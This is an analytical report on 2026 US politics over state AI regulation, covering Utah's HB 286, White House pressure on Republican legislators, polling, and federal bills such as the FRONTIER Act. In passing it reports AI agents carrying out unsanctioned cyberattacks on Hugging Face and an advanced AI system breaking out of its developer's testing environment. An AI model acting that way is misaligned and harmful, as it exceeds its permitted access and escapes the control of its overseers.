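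In December 2025, Cox told a room of technology executives that he would "much prefer" a Congress that could pass a bill, but that if it could not function, "then the states must act". Cabrera reported in *‘States must act’* that 12 Republican legislators in Utah had days earlier signed a letter opposing preemption in the annual defence bill. KUER reported that by February, Cox was saying that "regulation should be left to the states".

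Hawley, a senator from Missouri, opposed attempts to block state rules but was more willing to work with the administration. After the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March, he found "a lot to work with" in them, particularly on child safety online, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). Beecher Local had listed him among critics of the moratorium who were silent about the December order, but that article appeared the day after Trump signed it, too soon to read much into silence.

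Blackburn was one of two Tennesseans who ended up between the camps. She had led the Senate's removal of the moratorium to protect state laws, but by March 2026 she was promoting her own federal bill and praising the White House for giving Congress "a roadmap for crafting legislation". Her position had changed less than this suggests, since she had briefly accepted a five-year pause in 2025 and had always wanted federal protections for children.

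Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, told NPR that the proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws had been "really, genuinely scary" because it would have meant a ten-year "lockout of anybody with enforcement authority". He thought the White House's March recommendations were a step in the right direction but still worried about how close Trump was to the AI industry.

### Chatbots or frontier models?

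Many Republicans who defended state AI laws, including most of the Utah legislature's leaders, did not want those laws to cover how companies build their models. Kirk Cullimore, the Utah Senate majority leader, said that "the better place to protect kids" was at the level of products that "actually interface with consumers", the Deseret News (2026) reported. Legislative leaders also feared that rules on development would drive companies to countries with laxer laws, according to Cabrera.

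House Speaker Schultz belongs in this group. He was among the Utah Republicans who wrote to Congress against the moratorium in 2025, but he sympathised with the White House over HB 286 in 2026. He may not have changed his mind about states' powers, since he was promising at the same time to pass Fiefia's chatbot bill. His two positions are consistent if he thought states should regulate AI but not frontier models.

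Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored Texas's 2025 AI law, made a similar distinction. He told Bloomberg Government that states could legislate about "what AI could theoretically do" or about specific things they "absolutely do not want" it to do, and that the second approach worked better. By his test, a bill about catastrophic risk is at a disadvantage because its supporters are trying to prevent something that hasn't happened.

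Daniel McCay, a Utah state senator whom Fiefia was challenging in a Republican primary, said he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations", according to Butler Eagle's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI, a Utah Republican disagrees* (2026), an Associated Press story. He thought HB 286 "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business".

The bill could hardly have done that directly, since a developer that left Utah would still have had to comply with it. McCay may have meant that Utah would lose its reputation as a friendly place for AI firms. Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, made that argument more clearly. He told the Deseret News that he was surprised to see such a bill in a state that had "leaned so heavily in favor of inviting AI companies in".

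Hawley and DeSantis talked mostly about children. Hawley said meeting parents and reading their children's chats with AI had convinced him that "we've got to do something here to protect kids", according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). He also urged Republicans to think about voters whose electricity bills might rise because of data centres. Before Florida's special session, DeSantis released a video calling AI billionaires "the new digital Epsteins", a reference to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

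Chatbots were politically easier to regulate than frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* describes states turning to companion chatbots as "a safer path forward" while frontier-model bills stalled. But chatbot bills were not certain to pass. Utah's failed by three votes in the Senate, and Florida's bill, which MultiState counts among the frontier-model bills, was mainly about chatbots and consumers.

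Cox changed his position on this question the most. In December 2025 he had told the technology executives that government shouldn't tell companies how to develop AI. In February he still distinguished between a company competing with China and developing a model, which he called "one thing," and a company selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," which he said was a matter for him.

On September 14, 2026, Cox called on Congress to create "a consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI". He wanted safety incident reports from companies, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He also wanted the United States to stop selling China the components it needs for AI.

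The first two proposals were in HB 286. The third went further than the bill, which only required a developer to explain how it used outside assessors. So by September, Cox had become more willing to regulate developers, though he wanted Congress to do it by adopting much of what the White House had told Utah to drop in February.

Cox was responding to a recent incident in which AI agents carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He told CBS that the incident "should be very concerning to everyone". Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reported that other Republican governors were also urging federal safeguards. On the day of Cox's appeal, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two days later, Deseret News' *John Curtis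 breaks with Trump, calls for AI regulations* (2026) reported that Utah's Senator Curtis wanted swift hearings with AI executives.

In March, the signers defended bills aimed at "risks at leading AI labs" as well as bills protecting young people, but they did not say what a state should require of those labs. A signer who wanted only chatbot reminders could have agreed to that phrase without being willing to vote for HB 286.

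### Should the White House have stepped in?

Fiefia made the argument from principle most directly. He told Republican activists at a house meeting in April that defending the states mattered even more when their own party held the presidency, the Butler Eagle reported. Defending the states against Trump shows a Republican's commitment to the principle more clearly than defending them against a Democratic president would.

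Justin Haskins, a vice president of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to how the White House had opposed HB 286. If the bill was flawed, he wrote in the Washington Examiner the day after the March letter, "the responsible move is to propose fixes". His article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), also called the states a "primary safeguard" of liberty. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies was angrier, telling The Daily Signal that the administration was waging "a culture war against Trump's own base".

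Utah's Republican leaders mostly took the intervention calmly. Michael McKell, the Senate sponsor of HB 286, called it "refreshing" that the White House was engaging with the legislature, and said lawmakers would still work on child safety if they had to "walk away" from the bill. Schultz said the House would keep talking to the White House. The Deseret News wrote that state leaders seemed wary of defending the bill because the administration might take legal action, so their politeness may have been partly tactical.

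An unnamed White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact protections for children. This is literally consistent with the Utah memo, which opposed a bill but gave no order. However, a child protection plan made up about half of that bill, which the memo called unfixable.

The pressure reached beyond Utah and Florida. The Butler Eagle reported that AI bills also stalled in Louisiana and Missouri because the administration resisted them. Both states' governors had signed the 2025 letter against the moratorium, but no legislator from either state signed the March letter.

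Conservative groups were also divided. On March 24, leaders of more than 30 organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and Americans for Tax Reform, urged Congress to adopt Trump's framework, in a letter posted by Independent Women (2026). They complained that a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists" was shaping debates in state legislatures, but accepted that states should enforce their laws against fraud and harm to children. Some of the organisations, such as NetChoice, were technology trade groups. Like the 51 legislators, the signatories were gathered from people who already agreed with their letter.

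### What did Republican voters tell pollsters?

The 90 percent figure often cited by campaigners for HB 286 comes from the launch announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, which opens by claiming that 90 percent of Utah voters "support the bill". The finding was slightly different. Ninety percent of voters wanted the state to make AI developers adopt safety protocols that would "manage critical risks and protect children", and 76 percent felt strongly about it. Seventy-one percent worried more that Utah would regulate AI too little than too much.

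The announcement's text gives no pollster, sample size or dates for the survey, and it promotes the bill with praise from two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI. The survey's wording, as summarised there, also makes it hard to say no, because it mentions protecting children but not what the rules might cost or whether one national standard would be better. The claim had grown again by late February, when billboards in Salt Lake City read "90% of Utahns support AI transparency and child safety legislation", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026).

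The survey has no breakdown by party, but if half of the voters surveyed were Republicans, at least 80 percent of them must have agreed for the total to reach 90 percent. They agreed with a goal, however, which doesn't show how many would have backed Fiefia's bill over Trump's objection.

The Institute for Family Studies, whose own staff opposed the White House campaign, got a similar result nationally. It found that 90 percent of Americans, and 89 percent of Trump supporters, wanted Congress to put chatbot harms to minors ahead of preempting state AI laws. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a commentary critical of Sacks, reports the result without a date or sample size. The result doesn't show that 89 percent of Trump supporters opposed preemption, because the question asked people to rank the two goals, and a voter who wanted both could easily have put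 children's safety first.

More than 70 percent of Utah voters told the same institute in 2025 that AI companies should face "major financial fines or penalties" if, for instance, they gave terrorists bomb-making instructions or convinced a teenager to commit suicide, the Deseret News reported. That is support for punishing companies after a disaster, whereas HB 286 was mostly about what they must do beforehand.

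Quinnipiac University, which was not promoting a bill, found less enthusiasm among Republicans. In its March 2026 poll, about 6 in 10 Republicans and 9 in 10 Democrats wanted more government involvement in AI, according to the Butler Eagle, which did not report the sample size or exact wording. "Government" could mean Congress, so many of those Republicans may have agreed with Sacks that the federal government should write the rules.

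Another university poll, by Vanderbilt, found the reverse, with more Republicans than Democrats in favour of regulating AI. NPR reported this result without giving figures. The two polls probably asked different questions, which is a good reason not to rely on either comparison of the parties.

The polls suggest that most Republican voters wanted some rules for AI and cared most about children. They are much weaker evidence of who those voters thought should write the rules. Judging by the reported wording, none included a question about the signers' main complaint, which was that a president was pressing state legislators of his own party to drop a bill.

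### How much of the party did the 51 represent?

The letter's 51 signers made up only 1.3 percent of Republican state legislators. The NCSL counted 4,063 Republican legislators in August 2025, with 1,088 in state senates and 2,975 in lower chambers. That total excludes Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan. Ballotpedia's *State legislative elections, 2026* put the total at 4,073 in April 2026.

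The share of Republican legislators who signed varied widely by state. In Ohio, 13 of 89 signed, or about 15 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in the rest of the country. In Utah, where the White House had been most openly involved, 2 of 83 signed. ARI's bipartisan letters in 2025 drew a larger overall share of Republican legislators, about 3.2 percent in June and 2.5 percent in November.

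The other 98.7 percent of Republican state legislators did not necessarily support the White House. Many may never have seen the letter, and others may have shared the fear of angering the White House that Axios described. Signatures can also badly undercount Republican support for state AI regulation. No Florida legislator signed, but the state's Republican-led Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights 35–2 the next day.

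Roll-call votes like that one are better evidence of Republican support for state laws on chatbots and children than the letter is, because every member present had to choose. The governors' letter of 2025 is also better evidence that Republicans wanted states to act before Congress did, since well over half of the party's governors signed it. But a vote for a bill or a letter to Congress about a moratorium doesn't show what a Republican thought of the White House pressing state legislators.

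Although only 51 legislators signed it, the March letter showed organised Republican dissent in 22 states. Forty-six of the signers served in legislatures that Republicans controlled, where the administration's pressure could make the most difference. The signers were a self-selected group that an advocacy organisation had brought together, so the letter does not show that most Republican legislators agreed with them.

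## What happened after the letter was sent?

The letter reached the White House on March 3, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that organised it. On March 6, Axios reported that the White House had not directly answered questions about it. In Axios's view, the administration was still clearly telling states to back off on AI laws in almost all cases until a federal framework passed.

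The closest thing to a public answer came in April, when reporters asked about White House calls to other Republican states. An official told The Daily Signal that the administration was "eager to work with partners who will help us implement that policy", meaning Trump's plan for a national AI law. The signers had asked to be "partners in shaping a framework", but by April the administration had already written one, apparently without them, and wanted help implementing it.

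### Calls to more Republican states

The letter's first request was for the White House to stop trying to block state AI laws. Five weeks later, officials called Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee. Two members of the Tennessee state House had signed the letter.

Yager's bill, SB 2171, covered both large frontier developers and companion chatbots, much as HB 286 did in Utah. On March 24 he told one committee that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children, MultiState reported. On April 7 he told another committee that the White House had called that morning, and he backed an amendment to "delete some portions of the bill". The amendment removed the rules for frontier models. Axios reported that Yager assured his colleagues the bill no longer regulated a company simply for being a frontier developer and now covered "only chatbots".

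The Tennessee House passed its version 94–0 nine days later. Members probably voted on the narrower text. If so, the result shows strong support for chatbot rules but gives little evidence of support for or opposition to rules for frontier developers.

In Nebraska, Republican state senator Tanya Storer had introduced LB 1083, which originally resembled the transparency laws of California and New York. It was also narrowed to a chatbot bill. Axios' sources said White House officials had pushed for changes in both states, but Storer did not comment. The evidence of White House involvement is therefore weaker than in Tennessee, where the sponsor said publicly that the White House had suggested the amendment.

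In Missouri, Republican state senator Joe Nicola wanted his bill to make an AI system's owner or operator responsible for the harm it caused, deny AI legal personhood and ban harmful deepfake videos. The Daily Signal reported that the White House had called Missouri lawmakers, but Nicola said he made the call. He called Alex Meyer, director of the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, to argue for the bill after two fellow Republicans stalled it on the floor by citing the December order.

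Meyer's office had written the memo against HB 286. Meyer told Nicola that the bill was too broad, could hold back developers and included some penalties that were "a bit steep". Nicola disagreed but started work on an eleventh version to meet the objections. He said he had also been promised a conference call with the White House's AI policy staff, but a week later it had not happened. Nicola was willing to soften the bill for developers, but said the threat to withhold federal money "makes me want to push back even harder".

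Legislators in Louisiana gave up more. They had proposed nearly 20 AI bills, and about three weeks into the session, six legislators confirmed that they were shelving seven of the bills, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats*. The shelved bills included limits on using AI in health insurance decisions and a requirement to disclose its use in employment decisions. The Republican president of the state Senate, Cameron Henry, said he had spoken twice to the White House about AI legislation.

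Some of the legislators said the request to drop their bills came from Governor Jeff Landry's office. Landry had signed the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium nine months earlier. His spokeswoman would not say whether he had asked anyone to withdraw a bill because of Trump's threats. The Pelican Institute, a conservative think tank that works closely with Landry, was also campaigning against AI regulation, so the White House may not have been the only influence on him.

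According to the administration, these were ordinary policy discussions. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that the bills came up in "broader conversations" between federal and state officials about the president's priorities. That fairly describes Nicola's call, and perhaps Henry's. It fits Tennessee less well, because officials called on the morning of a hearing and the sponsor cut his bill the same day.

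The calls may also have hurt the administration in Congress, where it needed the support of Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri for a national law. A source involved in the Tennessee bill told The Daily Signal that intervening there had "sabotaged a lot of negotiation".

### Broadband money and the missing list

In Louisiana and Missouri, the December order's threat to withhold broadband money seems to have mattered at least as much as officials' phone calls. "Rural Louisiana needs that broadband money," said Vincent Cox, a Republican state representative who shelved two bills at the request of Landry's office. "I'm not going to jeopardize that." The two Missouri Republicans who held up Nicola's bill gave the same reason.

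The Daily Signal reported that Missouri could have lost almost $90 million, while MultiState put the figure at $900 million. One of these figures probably has a zero too many or too few. The larger one is more plausible for a big state with many rural residents, because the broadband programme's savings came to $21 billion nationwide, or more than $400 million per state on average.

The legislators had no way to know which laws would cost their states the money. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline to name the "onerous" state laws, MultiState reported. Broadband Breakfast's end-of-November review of the main federal moves against state AI laws doesn't include a published list. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the department had still not issued one or that the list had made little difference.

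The delay may have helped the administration, because cautious legislators who don't know which kinds of law are on the list have to treat any AI bill as a risk. Louisiana's legislators were confused about what Trump would object to, and the bills they dropped included one to limit chatbots' interaction with children, though the White House said it supported state laws on that subject. Nicola drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, pointing out that Texas had passed AI laws and kept its funding.

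The administration's legal campaign went ahead without the list. The Justice Department intervened against Colorado and Minnesota, which both have Democratic governors, while Republican states received phone calls. The letter probably had nothing to do with that difference, because Utah's Senate leaders had said in January, before it was sent, that the White House had backed away from challenging their state's approach in court.

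In July, the Federal Trade Commission acted on its assignment from the December order by voting 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The commission argued in the draft that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Colorado's governor had already signed a replacement for that act in May.

### What did the White House framework leave to the states?

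On March 20, 17 days after the letter, the White House published the recommendations to Congress that the December order had called for. The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI safety and discrimination. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, but it put the administration in conflict with Republican as well as Democratic states, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

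Under the framework, states would have kept the power to pass laws that protect children and prevent child abuse. This addressed one of the signers' concerns, but Trump had already told his advisers in December not to propose preempting child-safety laws. The framework offered the signers much less on the state laws they had defended on transparency and "risks at leading AI labs".

The exception had some effect. By about the end of March, only three AI bills had reached a floor vote in Louisiana. All three targeted sexual images of children, and all passed unanimously. "We're passing child safety bills," Henry said. But the exception did not save the Louisiana chatbot bill, and Tennessee's sponsor kept his child-safety provisions only by giving up the rest.

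Deseret News (2026) reported that by April 8 the framework appeared to have stalled in Congress, where its lack of consumer protections seemed to have made a majority unattainable. It also reported that Utah's leaders had asked their members of Congress to bring the state's AI policy lab to Washington, and that US Representative Mike Kennedy had taken up the idea. The lab was working with a company that uses AI to help prescribe common drugs. This was close to what the signers meant when they wrote that state experiments "can inform national frameworks", but the request went through Congress, not the White House.

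In June the White House offered to support some of Congress's technology bills in return for preemption of some state AI laws, Axios reported. Blackburn, who led the talks, wanted the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which is aimed at deepfakes. Her spokesperson said the package would not preempt every law on AI or child safety. The White House was again negotiating with Congress over what states could do, and there was no sign that state legislators took part.

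### The Great American AI Act and the June letter

Meanwhile, two House members were working on their own compromise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted stronger oversight of AI companies. On June 4, they and four colleagues released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use or deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives examples from a document that Trahan's office released with the draft. California could not have enforced its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been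 "federalized", which the draft did not distinguish from preemption, though state attorneys general could have enforced the new federal standards.

Those standards closely resembled the first half of HB 286. Developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold would have had to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risk, which the draft defined by the same levels of casualties and property damage. The framework also had to cover model weights and internal use, as HB 286's safety plan did. The fines were heavier than in HB 286, at up to $1 million a day. The three House Republicans who backed the draft wanted the federal government to impose most of what the White House had called unfixable in Utah's bill.

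ARI opposed the draft and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop the preemption. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. In 2025 he had complained that the moratorium was too broad and offered nothing in return. The draft was narrower and did offer something, so he was now objecting to the ceiling itself. LawAI wrote in a commentary that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step".

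On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the three-year preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter. Unlike the March letter, it was addressed to Congress, had both Democratic and Republican signers, and did not ask the White House to stop doing anything.

The signers said the draft would override state laws on AI development "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This was wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft would have created detailed federal duties. It was more accurate about the other state laws the signers mentioned, which covered models trained on copyrighted work, discrimination against workers or homebuyers, and consumer privacy. Federal rules about biological weapons or escaped models would not replace any of those laws. The signers also predicted that technology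 companies would use the override provision in court against laws it was never meant to cover.

Nineteen of the 51 March signers also signed the June letter, according to a comparison of the two lists of names. They included Louis Blessing, who co-led the June letter, and six of the 12 other Ohio legislators who signed in March. Thad Claggett and Scott Stadthagen were among the 32 who did not sign again. Those 32 did not necessarily change their minds, since some Republicans may have preferred not to sign alongside Democrats, or may have found a temporary federal rule with safety duties more acceptable than the White House's approach.

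Two Utah legislators signed in March and seven in June, when Democrats could also sign. Heidi Balderree and Paul Cutler signed both times, and Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, signed in June. Two Louisiana legislators also signed in June. Nobody from Florida, Missouri or Nebraska signed, three of the states where the White House had discussed AI bills with lawmakers.

### From the FRONTIER Act to the autumn elections

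Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes duties that vary with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Erin Houchin of Indiana, one of the Republican sponsors, argued that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

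The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, dropped the general ban on state laws about AI development. Section 9(b) would instead bar states from imposing new duties on developers regarding transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the people and companies that use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce laws that don't single out AI.

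The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It had not become law by the end of September, when Congress was about to leave for the midterm elections. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that even warnings of an existential threat seemed unlikely to get Congress or Trump to act before the elections. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing was what the outlet called a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on electricity bills. Two weeks earlier, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

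That remark is hard to reconcile with his own policy. At the start of June he had signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models before their release, so he evidently accepted that the government had some reason to look at what these models could do. HB 286 would have addressed the same concern differently, by making companies publish summaries of their own assessments.

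In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote that Democrats had won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. She also announced a tougher version of the FRONTIER Act, under which independent evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies, developers would have to report near misses, and the government could order a company to pause a model if the company failed to control a catastrophic risk. Trahan wrote that the administration had consistently argued against "any guardrails". That claim is too broad, given the framework's exception for child-safety laws and the June order on voluntary reviews, but it fairly describes how the White House treated HB 286.

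Trahan had also changed her position on the states. In July she promised developers "a single, clear national standard". In a summary dated November 19 she proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. The two versions would treat a law like HB 286 differently.

| Part of HB 286 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | With Trahan's proposed floor |
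|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and risk summaries for frontier models | Barred | Stands only if more protective than the federal rules |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Barred | Stands only if more protective than the federal rules |
| Child protection plan | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Unclear | Unclear |

The floor would help states in general but might not protect HB 286. Fiefia's bill did not require outside audits or let officials pause a model, so its catastrophic-risk half could well count as weaker than Trahan's new version. Utah would then have to pass something stricter than the bill the White House had already rejected. Broadband Breakfast also asked who would decide whether a state law was "more protective", which companies and states would probably fight over in court.

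Trahan's plan has other obstacles. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses, so she will have to introduce hers again. She presented the revision as her own work, and Obernolte may not accept a federal minimum that lets every state set stricter rules. He told the public in July that the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". Trump can also veto the bill if the new Congress passes it.

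### Fiefia's election to the Utah Senate

Fiefia spent the first half of 2026 running for the state Senate against Dan McCay, the Republican incumbent who had said HB 286 would drive Utah out of the AI business. The Associated Press' *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) describes him as campaigning "with a pledge to tackle AI". Fiefia won the Republican primary on June 23 by 69.5 to 30.5 percent and was elected in November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

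The primary shows that a Utah Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily among Republican voters, but not that he won because of AI. *Why Utah incumbents learned a hard lesson on primary election night* (Winslow, 2026) reports that other incumbents also lost that night, including Senator Adams. McCay may have lost mainly because he was an incumbent.

Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader who had received the White House memo, lost his seat in November to a Democrat, Shana Anderson. KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat* reported that she led by thousands of votes. Democrats did well across the country, and Winslow (2026) wrote in *After the 'blue wave,' new leadership is chosen on Utah's Capitol Hill* that they might have ended the Republican supermajority in Utah's legislature. There is no more reason to attribute Cullimore's defeat to AI than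 there is to attribute McCay's to it.

The two results still matter for any successor to HB 286, because in January the Senate will gain the bill's author and lose its most powerful sceptic. Fiefia also leads a national task force of younger legislators on state AI policy with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. In 2025 he acknowledged that people were worried about conflicting state laws and said "that's why we're coming together". The signers had offered to promote consistency between states without saying how, and a group like this is one way to do it.

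### Did the letter change anything?

The letter's first request failed. Officials kept discussing state bills with legislators, and at least two of those bills lost their frontier AI rules. Tennessee was no better protected than Nebraska, even though two Tennessee representatives had signed the letter and nobody from Nebraska had.

States kept passing AI laws after the letter. According to Fortune (2026), Connecticut, Washington and Utah had by mid-June required developers to embed data in digital content so that people could tell whether AI had made or altered it, while some Republican-led states held back. Illinois passed what Trahan calls the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies. But legislators had been passing AI laws for years before the letter, and Illinois Democrats did not need encouragement from its 51 Republican signatories.

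White House pressure worked best on legislators who belonged to the president's party or needed his broadband money. As a result, Republican states dropped their frontier bills, while California, New York and Illinois kept their laws. Trump had named those three states as unreasonable regulators when he signed the December order. If other states copy an existing frontier law, it will probably be one that Democrats wrote.

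The letter also had little to do with the defeat of preemption in Congress. The Senate had rejected the moratorium in 2025, before the letter was written, and the March 2026 framework drew complaints about consumer protection. ARI had organised large letters to Congress twice before, so it would probably have organised the June one anyway. State opposition may have helped persuade Trahan to propose a floor, but she credited months of comments from "a broad coalition of stakeholders" and did not single out either letter.

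After March 3, the White House came closer to treating state legislators as partners, as the signers had asked, though the legislators still had to make most of the concessions. In February it had told Utah that HB 286 could not be fixed and reportedly offered no amendments. In April officials suggested that Yager make specific cuts, and Meyer told Nicola which parts of his bill he disliked. The letter might have encouraged this change, but Utah's billboards and bad headlines had already given officials a reason to be more tactful, and the published framework gave them specific terms to offer, which they did not have in February.
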